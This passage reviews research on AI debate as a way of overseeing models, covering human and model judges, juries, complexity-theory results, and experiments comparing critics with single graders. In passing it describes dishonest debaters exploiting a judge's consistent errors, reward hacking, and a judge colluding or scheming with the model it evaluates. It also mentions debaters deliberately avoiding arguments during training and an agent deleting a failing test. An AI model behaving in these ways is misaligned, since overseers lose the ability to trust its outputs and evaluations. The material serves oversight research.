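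The debaters also had to stay consistent with a broader position. In one debate about American aviation policy in the 1970s, one side said that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The other side had to maintain that there was nothing to ban because reliable supersonic aircraft didn't exist, and its opponent cited Concorde as a counterexample.

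Human participants made 507 decisions across five experiments, and each saw only one debate or consultancy. Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after judging a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, a bigger increase than after debate.

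In a further experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before reading the debate, but the result wasn't significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the evidence for that is weak.

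The table compares the people who judged alone with the main model judges, which had no instructions about what to believe. The *p*-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
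| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The paper's title claims that humans correct their judgments through debate and weaker models do not, which is a little too strong for these numbers. GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but the drop isn't significant at the usual threshold of .05, and a consultant also lowered its accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The clear failure is Gemma-3-4B, a small open model whose accuracy fell from fairly good to no better than chance.

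Every model in the table except Gemma was far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate. The people began below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. They ended at 57.6%, but with 92 judges the margin of error is about ten points either way, so it isn't certain that they ended above chance. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after the debate while the people's rose, but a developer choosing a judge for these questions would still pick Claude over a typical participant.

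People had more to gain from debate because they knew less. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the models' training data probably contained most of the facts. If a judge is already right 93% of the time, debate can correct few of its answers but could talk it out of many correct ones. The different results for people and models may therefore come from what each already knew about Concorde rather than from how well they weigh arguments.

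To remove the head start, Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic, which brought their initial accuracy close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant improvements. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 changed little. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true and slightly less accurate when it was false, as though the debate had reinforced that belief. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it given strong enough reasons, so a judge that didn't change its answers may have been following the first instruction.

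*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate helps people more than consultancy does, based on claims about COVID-19, 448 sessions of each kind, and both mainstream and sceptical judges. The evidence about models bears less directly on the sceptic's argument. Carro and colleagues trained no policy and assigned the debaters their sides, so no answer was written to earn a reward. Their "before" column resembles a single grader in that the judge hears no argument. But a single grader in training reads a policy's full solution, which may have become persuasive because the policy was trained against that grader. Their study therefore can't show whether a critic improves on that grader's rewards.

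### Juries of people and juries of models

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask several. Carro and colleagues sorted the verdicts of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident members got more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any human arrangement in the study. In another experiment, people discussed the debate in small groups, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Three judges per transcript would raise the illustrative run to 256,000 hours, so a human jury is realistic for audits but hardly for every reward.

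Model juries cost much less than human judges but improved accuracy less. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs decided by majority vote, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance. When the copies had to discuss the case until they reached a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. More than half of the judges in the minority changed sides, compared with 5% of those in the majority. In panels that didn't need a consensus, outnumbered judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three.

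When Carro and colleagues drew seven judges from different companies' models and gave them different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven identical models, accuracy fell slightly after discussion. They can't say whether the different models or the different personas caused the improvement. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about asking the same model repeatedly, which is one of the cheap ways to strengthen a single grader, because copies that share a mistaken belief will all repeat it.

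### What a person supplies besides accuracy

On a task such as writing fair summaries, the only standard of fairness is what people consider fair on reflection. Human verdicts are direct, if imperfect, evidence of that standard. Replacing them with a model's predictions would lose that evidence, even if the model judged as accurately as a person.

A model judge can agree well with people overall and still misrepresent their views. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on European executives' decisions, used DeepSeek v4-Pro to grade the answers alongside human evaluators. Its scores correlated better with the human scores than the human scores did with one another. But it overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and this wider spread inflated the correlation. The exaggeration alone wouldn't mislead a policy much, since it preserves the ranking. *EuroExec* also reports that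 the judge missed the diversity of human opinion, which matters more for training. Where people are evenly split, a judge that always favours one side will push the policy towards that side.

Human feedback is an indirect guide to what users want. As Michael pointed out in his talk, the person giving the feedback usually isn't the user the answer is for, and doesn't know what that user had in mind. He thought people could agree on reasonable norms for truthfulness, which one model could then learn to apply. He was much less hopeful about a single model of what people want, because people want different things and are often wrong about what they want. Human judges would therefore be easier to replace on factual questions than on questions of value.

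A person also makes different mistakes from a model. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which strong model judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, but favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers they had written themselves. Favouring their own answers is a problem when the judge and the policy are related models. Model graders can also err consistently in one direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and other models graded the written test. The graders all gave higher marks than the human committee and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses it had found. This was a single exam with models that are now old, but a training judge that errs in this way produces the kind of false positives that lead to reward hacking.

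A frozen judge repeats its mistakes in every batch, whereas mistakes by many different people partly cancel out. In the three experiments from which Carro and colleagues drew their voters, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If three such people err independently, their majority is right 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups of three achieved. With only 72 groups, the match could be luck, and people also share some weaknesses, such as favoring confident prose.

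A judge model trained differently from the policy may provide some of this independence without people. In Carro and colleagues' main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge from the same family as the debaters, and among the large commercial models it lost the most accuracy after debate. They suggest it may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit. Blind spots shared with the debaters would explain the result equally well, and one judge isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

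## Whether the theory behind debate holds when the judge is a model

There is a mathematical argument that the rules of debate can compensate for a model judge's weaknesses. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved that a judge of modest ability can settle questions far too large for it to check alone, provided that two able debaters narrow the dispute to one small step. The proof concerns an idealised judge, so its implications for a language model are not obvious.

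### How a dispute shrinks to one addition

Suppose Alice claims that 14 + 27 + 9 + 31 + 22 + 8 + 17 + 40 is 178, and Bob disagrees. The correct total is 168. The judge can add two numbers but has no time to add eight. Alice must split any disputed sum into halves and give a total for each, and Bob must then pick the half he thinks is wrong.

| Claim in dispute | Alice's totals for the halves | Bob's choice |
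|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers make 178 | 81 and 97 | The last four numbers |
| 22 + 8 + 17 + 40 = 97 | 30 and 67 | The last two numbers |
| 17 + 40 = 67 | None, since the judge can check this | |

The judge adds 17 and 40, gets 57, and rules against Alice. She couldn't avoid losing once she had claimed a wrong total, because either at least one of her two halves was wrong or the halves didn't add up to her total, which the judge would notice. If she had claimed 168, all her subtotals could have been true, and Bob would have found no error to challenge.

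The judge did three additions instead of seven. For a sum of 1,048,576 numbers, it would do 20 instead of more than a million. But Alice has to know all the subtotals, and Bob has to know which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the primes below a very large number. The judge checks one addition per round and, at the end, whether a single number is prime.

### The 2018 theorem

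Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They ask which yes/no questions the judge can settle as it gets more help.

If one model proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find, as with a large sudoku. Irving and colleagues match this level to ordinary reinforcement learning, so AI feedback with a single grader belongs at this level too. A critic's reply takes the judge one level higher, and each further turn adds another. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a program can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is which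 player wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that neither debater ever misses its best move, even if finding it takes an astronomical amount of computation. It also assumes the designer can choose a judge to suit the problem, such as one that adds pairs of numbers correctly for the long sum. It doesn't show that an existing judge will be good enough. Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only". They expect that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits debate, but they leave open whether people are above it. Nobody has located the threshold for language models either.

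Training may also fail to reach optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one of them can win by lying again.

### What optimal play delivers with a model judge

The theorem requires only that the judge be a fixed procedure. A frozen language model with an output limit meets this requirement better than a person, who gets tired and changes their mind.

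When the judge is a model, optimal play in a debate produces the answer that the model would endorse after the best arguments on both sides. That answer can differ a great deal from the one the model would endorse as a single grader, either immediately or after reasoning alone. For example, a model that can't reliably add eight numbers may accept a wrong total of 178 when it sees only the answer, but no debater could defend that total to it against a competent opponent.

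Now suppose the judge has one false belief, that 17 + 40 = 67. If Alice claims the correct total of 168, Bob leads the debate to the last pair, the judge rejects her 57, and she loses. She would win by claiming 178. The theorem still holds, because 178 is the total this judge would reach if it did all seven additions itself. Debate extends both the judge's competence and its error to the whole sum. Even in a sum of a million numbers, one pair that the judge gets wrong is enough to defeat the correct answer, since an optimal opponent will steer the debate to it.

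The same applies to values. Two debaters arguing over whether an AI agent behaved acceptably may narrow the dispute to whether deleting one failing test was acceptable. The judge then has to apply its own standard. If that standard differs from most people's, optimal play will lead to a verdict that follows the judge's standard. The theorem doesn't refer to human values, which enter a debate only through the judge.

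Random errors are less of a problem. Suppose a judge slips at random in one addition out of a thousand. It would almost certainly get a million-number sum wrong alone, but in a debate where it has only 20 additions to check, it would slip about 2% of the time. A debater also can't plan around random slips the way it can learn to exploit a consistent mistake.

The digit experiment in the 2018 paper shows both effects. The debaters searched through 10,000 simulated continuations before each move, so they played close to optimally. The judge, an image classifier, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. In six-pixel debates the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. Successful lies were concentrated on a few digits. The classifier was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8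 or that a 4 was a 9, whereas its errors on random pixels were more scattered. Irving and colleagues think the rules were partly responsible. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to an empty spot that an 8 would have filled.

Kenton and colleagues think that training language models to debate will by default lead them to hack the judge, unless the rules restrict them. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) studied the problem theoretically. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries may reduce the risk. The sum shows why the jury has to be diverse. If three judges each get a different pair wrong, the majority is right about every pair, but three copies of one judge will all accept 67. Carro and colleagues' own experiments give this idea only limited support,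 since none of their multi-judge protocols, including the mixed panels, significantly improved the accuracy of model judges.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters can't play optimally, and the 2018 theorem leaves open whether an honest debater with realistic resources could beat a dishonest one. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which it can. The simplest applies cross-examination to a full written argument, so the judge checks only the step the opposing debater disputes. The honest debater needs little more computation than working through the problem takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

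The theory also allows for judgments on which people disagree. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would call it clearly flawed. Bob objects, and several human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 3/4. Both sides therefore have a reason to predict human judgments accurately, even when people disagree.

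This version also assumes that small shifts in individual judgments don't add up to a large shift in the conclusion. If the probability behind every judgment changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by at most *K* points. The number of judgments needed grows with *K*², so an argument that depends on a long series of close judgments can take more work to settle by debate than by reading it in full.

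The 2023 results also require an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time, and they treat human judgment as a source of correct answers, apart from random variation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this source will probably be flawed in practice, because developers train reward models to approximate human judgment from limited examples. They leave open whether debate still works when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions, which is the most important case when the judge is a model.

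A model judge also makes these savings less valuable, which helps the sceptic. For human judges, checking one step instead of a million is a huge advantage. But the debaters use at least as much computation as it takes to go through every step, and a developer could instead pay for the model judge to check them all. That might even be cheaper if the judge is a smaller model than the debaters. Debate would still give the judge fewer chances to make random errors, but the claim that a single grader could never check every step would no longer hold.

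The sceptic's reply doesn't apply to questions whose full argument is too long for anyone to write out. Debaters on those questions have to proceed as in the long sum, where Alice expands only the disputed part.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

This kind of debate, called recursive debate, has a weakness known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it appeared in debate experiments. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard parts, one of which is false, so that neither side can tell which.

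The standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and says of each that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but the rules require him to say which, and he can only guess. Alice then divides the interval he picks into ten more, and he has to guess again. Both debaters know she is wrong, but Bob will almost certainly lose.

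*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role from locating the flaw to estimating the probability that each of Alice's statements is true. Alice then picks a statement whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, her reward is the statement's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's probability.

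Suppose that exactly one of the ten statements is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. Alice picks one at random and says 0.9 is too low. Nine times out of ten the statement is true and she earns 0.1. Otherwise it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" gives the same average. Bob can also give Alice's main claim a probability near zero, because he knows the ten statements can't all be true. Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw from him if she doesn't know where it is either.

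Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a correct argument, so the protocol guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right is far less stable. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and no two errors ever occur together, the proof always contains an error, so ρ = 1,000.

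The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. This protects against false answers but means that some true ones have no winning defence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers might have a program verify mathematical proofs and keep debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. If they are right, this protocol is not best suited to the maths problems on which Kenton and colleagues train debaters.

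The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the proven bound on how much more grows eightfold with each statement Alice adds to a split. With ten statements, that factor alone is about a billion, so she has to divide her argument into a few parts at a time. Training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates, where *d* is the number of rounds, before the difference between honest and dishonest play becomes visible. For the drug example with five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of its authors found the error and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

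As in the earlier results, a judge decides the last round, and its verdict is treated as the truth. The protocol removes an advantage one debater had over the other, but it can't correct a false belief the judge already holds.

### From a theorem to a trained model

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in their sketch is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, working for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection.

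The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
2. Debaters who play that well give correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that share small.
4. The setting is safe enough to tolerate the errors that remain.

The second claim depends on the judge, which the sketch assumes is a model simulating a human. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for two limits on systematic error, one on how far people's judgments differ from reality and one on how far the simulation differs from people's judgments. They expect random errors to even out over training. Developers could test the first limit on maths problems with known answers, though the results might not carry over to other subjects. The second limit could fail if the judge deliberately misrepresents what people think, possibly in collusion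 with the model it is judging. Buhl and colleagues would look for evidence that the judge cannot scheme in this way, but they doubt that this will work for very capable judges.

They also limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research that do not involve value judgments. Even the most detailed argument for debate with a simulated judge therefore does not cover the judge's values.

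Some of the other gaps come from debating in ordinary language. A debater can use a word in one sense in one subclaim and a different sense in the next, whereas a number in a long sum means the same thing in every line. A judge that sees only the last small question wouldn't notice the change. A debater might also avoid trying some strong counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out. They conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques".

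In *When Debate Fails*, a paper from an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator both started from a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and later from versions with three and eight billion. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final subclaims.

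Neither debater learned much. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and in the main run its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover still behaved much like the original model, and its average reward was negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

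Guan and Hou's experiment can't establish their conclusion that the theory's incentives don't turn into behaviour that models can learn by gradient-based training, and that the cause is structural rather than a matter of scale. They list the small models and shallow debates among its limitations, and they did not measure obfuscation. They also trained the estimator on the stronger models' labels for its subclaims, whereas the protocol consults the judge only in the last round. Their judge was far more capable than the debaters, the reverse of the situation debate is meant for. The result does show that the right rewards aren't sufficient. The debaters must already be able to divide a claim sensibly and estimate probabilities, or the reward has nothing useful to reinforce.

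### How short the experimental debates are

Most experiments use a much simpler format than these theorems describe. Elasky and colleagues, who distinguish their protocol from the theoretical versions, allow at most two rounds of speeches after the proposer's answer. Leaving out the rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's performance. Buhl and colleagues note that most earlier experiments also had little recursion.

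In the 2018 theorem, an answer followed by one critique is only one level above a single grader. But one critique can be enough if the proposer has written out every step. If Alice had listed all her subtotals at the start, Bob could have pointed straight to the error, 17 + 40 = 67. The proposer-critic format is therefore closest to the 2023 protocol, with two differences. The proposer may skip steps, and the judge reads the whole exchange instead of checking a single step, so persuasive writing by either side can influence the judge. Obfuscated arguments have little room to develop in such short debates. They would become a danger if the answer were too long to write out in full, such as a claim about everything an agent did over several days. The debaters would then have to divide the question many times before the judge could check anything.

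## When a critic makes a model judge's verdict more accurate

The simplest way to test a critic involves no training. Researchers collect a fixed set of answers and have a model judge mark each one right or wrong, once with a critique and once without. If the verdicts are more accurate with the critique, the critic has supplied something the judge missed alone. Verdict accuracy is much easier to measure than the quality of a trained policy, but better verdicts don't guarantee a better policy.

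### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In early experiments with model judges, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two language models read a long passage and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers, and short quotations that a program had checked against the passage. Judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy or when they saw only the question and the answers, and more persuasive debaters helped them more.

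Hiding the story from the judge favours debate. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak before he sailed. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess, and will be right about half the time. If one debater quotes the line in which the mate warns the captain, the judge has the answer. The debater only had to show the judge a line it hadn't seen, without finding a flaw in anyone's reasoning. A single grader in AI feedback usually sees the whole question and answer, so a critic can't help it merely by quoting from them.

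Checked quotations also handicap the dishonest debater, who can't make up evidence. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) lacks this safeguard. Its "blind" judge relied on the debaters' descriptions of an image, and the paper warns in its limitations section that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by describing things that aren't in the image.

### The 2024 comparison across nine tasks

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the benefit remains when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five hid nothing from the judge and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. One used images that both the debaters and the judge could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four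 models judged.

In the baseline, the judge chose between the two candidate answers without any arguments. This resembles a single grader, except that the judge usually saw only the answers, without worked solutions. The table compares debate with this baseline.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = .037) |
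| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = .1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

So the advantage mostly disappeared when no article was hidden from the judge. Even on the tasks with an article, every judge did best when it read the article itself. More skilled debaters also made the judge more accurate mainly on those tasks, probably because the judge depended on the debaters for information.

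Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from the arguments, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had little to gain from them because it was judging copies of itself. Of the two judges in between, one benefited slightly and the other showed no detectable benefit. They also suspect that the judges' training was partly responsible, because developers tune models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates. Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict either made no difference or made their verdicts worse.

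The study also tested debates in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to a proposer facing a critic. The judge caught many more wrong choices in these debates than when a lone consultant defended its own choice, but it accepted slightly fewer right ones. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the debater's choice was right 84% of the time. At that rate, each percentage point of accuracy lost on right answers cancels out more than five points gained on wrong ones, so a judge can become much better at spotting errors without becoming more accurate overall.

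### Five pairs of models on code and logic

The 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues test the sceptic's argument better, because they used recent models, hid nothing from the judge, and included a single grader. In each of five pairs, a stronger model played proposer and critic and a weaker one judged. Three pairs worked on programming-contest problems, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. These three pairs were Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B (the large Qwen pair), Qwen3.5-35B judged by Qwen3-4B (the small Qwen pair), and gpt-oss-120B judged by gpt-oss-20B. The other two pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, worked on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which show a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver has to infer the rule and produce the exact output for a new grid.

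The gap in ability between each model and its judge varied a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles while its judge solved only 12.5%, but Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the programming problems and its judge solved 65.2%.

The judge ruled on the proposer's answers in four formats:

- Single grader: the judge reads only the answer.
- Consultancy: the proposer goes on to defend its own answer, and nobody objects.
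- Critique only: the judge reads the answer and one statement from the critic, who may agree or object.
- Full debate: the proposer and critic then exchange rebuttals.

Elasky and colleagues scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which needs a worked example. Out of 1,000 programs written by Qwen3.5-122B, about 737 were correct and 263 wrong. As a single grader, the judge accepted 170 of the wrong ones and rejected 47 of the correct ones. After one critique, it accepted 79 wrong ones and rejected 34 correct ones. The F1 score for each class is

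F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors),

where the hits are the right verdicts on that class and the errors are all the wrong verdicts. For correct programs, the single grader gets 1,380/1,597 = 0.86. For wrong programs it gets only 186/403 = 0.46, and the average of the two, 0.66, is its macro-F1. With the critique, the scores are 0.93 and 0.77, and the average is 0.85. Accuracy rises from 78% to 89%.

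In the paper's main comparison, full debate scored 14.0 points higher than consultancy on the large Qwen pair and on Gemini, and 15.7 points higher on Opus. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain on the large Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained highly significant. On gpt-oss and the small Qwen pair, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. On the three pairs that gained, the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points.

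### Debate against the single grader

The comparison with the single grader is the one that matters for the sceptic's argument. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairs on olympiad-style maths and published macro-F1 for all eight pairs in each format. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

| Task and debating model | Single grader | Consultancy | Critique only | Full debate | Full debate minus single grader |
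|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +0.187 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +0.152 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +0.172 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +0.002 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | +0.010 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +0.049 |
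| Maths, gpt-oss-120B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | −0.004 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | −0.050 |

Accuracy rises for four pairs, barely changes for three and falls for one. For the code and logic pairs, the paper also tests a single critique against the single grader. The gains are significant for the large Qwen pair (*p* < .001), Gemini (*p* = .001) and Opus (*p* = .010), but not for the other two. The published tests on maths compare debate only with consultancy, so the +0.049 and −0.050 could be due to chance.

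On maths, the conclusion depends on the baseline. Debate beats consultancy on all three pairs, by 0.155 for the large Qwen pair. But consultancy does much worse on maths than the single grader, because a proposer defending its own solution persuades the judge to accept wrong ones. Most of debate's apparent gain over consultancy therefore comes from removing errors that consultancy introduces, and with gpt-oss the whole gain does.

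Debate's effect on false positives also depends on the model. On the large Qwen pair, the judge wrongly accepted 17.0% of all answers as a single grader and 8.7% after full debate. With Gemini the share fell from 13.3% to 8.3%, but with Opus 4.5 it rose slightly, from 16.0% to 18.5%. Opus improved on correct answers instead. As a single grader, it rejected so many solutions it couldn't find itself that wrongly rejected answers made up 21.0% of its verdicts, and after debate they made up 0.8%. A critic can therefore make a judge much more accurate without making it less likely to accept wrong answers.

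### The dispute over macro-F1

Julian Michael, who had called the protocol a scaffolded grader, also questioned the use of macro-F1, which favours a judge that accepts and rejects answers about equally often, even if it is guessing. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts answers at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them and about 0.40 when it accepts 90%, though it is right just as often. Consultancy inclines judges to accept answers, so debate might score better merely because it makes them reject more.

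Elasky and colleagues agreed that the preprint had this problem but disputed that it explained the results. For the large Qwen pair on code, they calculated that random judges with the same acceptance rates would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. That is a difference of about 0.01, compared with the 0.14 they had measured. They defended macro-F1 by arguing that plain accuracy overrates judges that accept too readily. A judge that accepts everything from a proposer who is right 60.8% of the time is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

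They also published the plain accuracy figures that Michael had asked for. Debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy, by 10.8 points with Gemini, 10.9 with Opus and 7.6 with the large Qwen pair on code. On maths, the large Qwen pair gained only 2.5 points of accuracy despite gaining 0.155 in macro-F1, so Michael was right that macro-F1 can make an effect look bigger. But the pattern across code and logic holds for plain accuracy too, including when debate is compared with the single grader. According to the paper's error rates, full debate was more accurate than the single grader by 15.9 points with Gemini, 17.7 with Opus, 9.6 with the large Qwen pair and 2.7 with the small Qwen pair. With gpt-oss, it was 0.2 points less accurate.

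Elasky and colleagues also used Youden's J, the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A judge that answers at random scores zero, however often it accepts. J is arguably the most useful of these measures when the verdict is used as a reward. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, J is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones.

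The effect of a critique on J can be calculated from the paper's acceptance rates. With the large Qwen pair, one critique raised the judge's acceptance rate by 1.8 points for correct programs and lowered it by 35.0 points for wrong ones, so J rose by 36.8 points. J rose by 32.8 points with Gemini and 24.8 with Opus 4.5. Opus accepted 8.5 points more of the wrong answers after a critique, but also 33.3 points more of the correct ones. J rose by 4.0 points with the small Qwen pair and fell by 3.6 with gpt-oss, but neither change was significant. These figures are only a rough guide to training, because they are averages over different problems, and a policy also has to learn which of several answers to the same problem is best.

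### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairs to their two conditions, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critique. The next table shows both for the code and logic pairs. The critic's macro-F1 is calculated from its published error rates, counting agreement with the proposer as a verdict of "correct". The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right.

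| Debating model | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after critique | Judge checks, alone | Judge checks, after critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 61% | 25% |

In the three pairs that gained accuracy, the critic is far better than the judge alone, and the judge ends up about as good as the critic. The gpt-oss critic is worse than its judge, and the critic in the small Qwen pair is hardly better than its judge, so neither can help its judge much.

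A critic's being better at checking solutions than at producing them doesn't predict whether it will help the judge. Models tend to have this advantage, and people often cite it as the reason critique should work. All five debating models had it, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. They solved 60–74% of the problems but judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. The advantage doesn't help if the judge can already check solutions as well as the critic can.

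The comparison between critic and judge also suggests that improving the judge could bring the same benefit. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the large Qwen pair by replacing the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, which was already the proposer and critic. The single grader's macro-F1 rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while the score with a critique stayed at 0.847. The critic's contribution therefore shrank from 0.185 to 0.046, which was still significant (*p* = .002).

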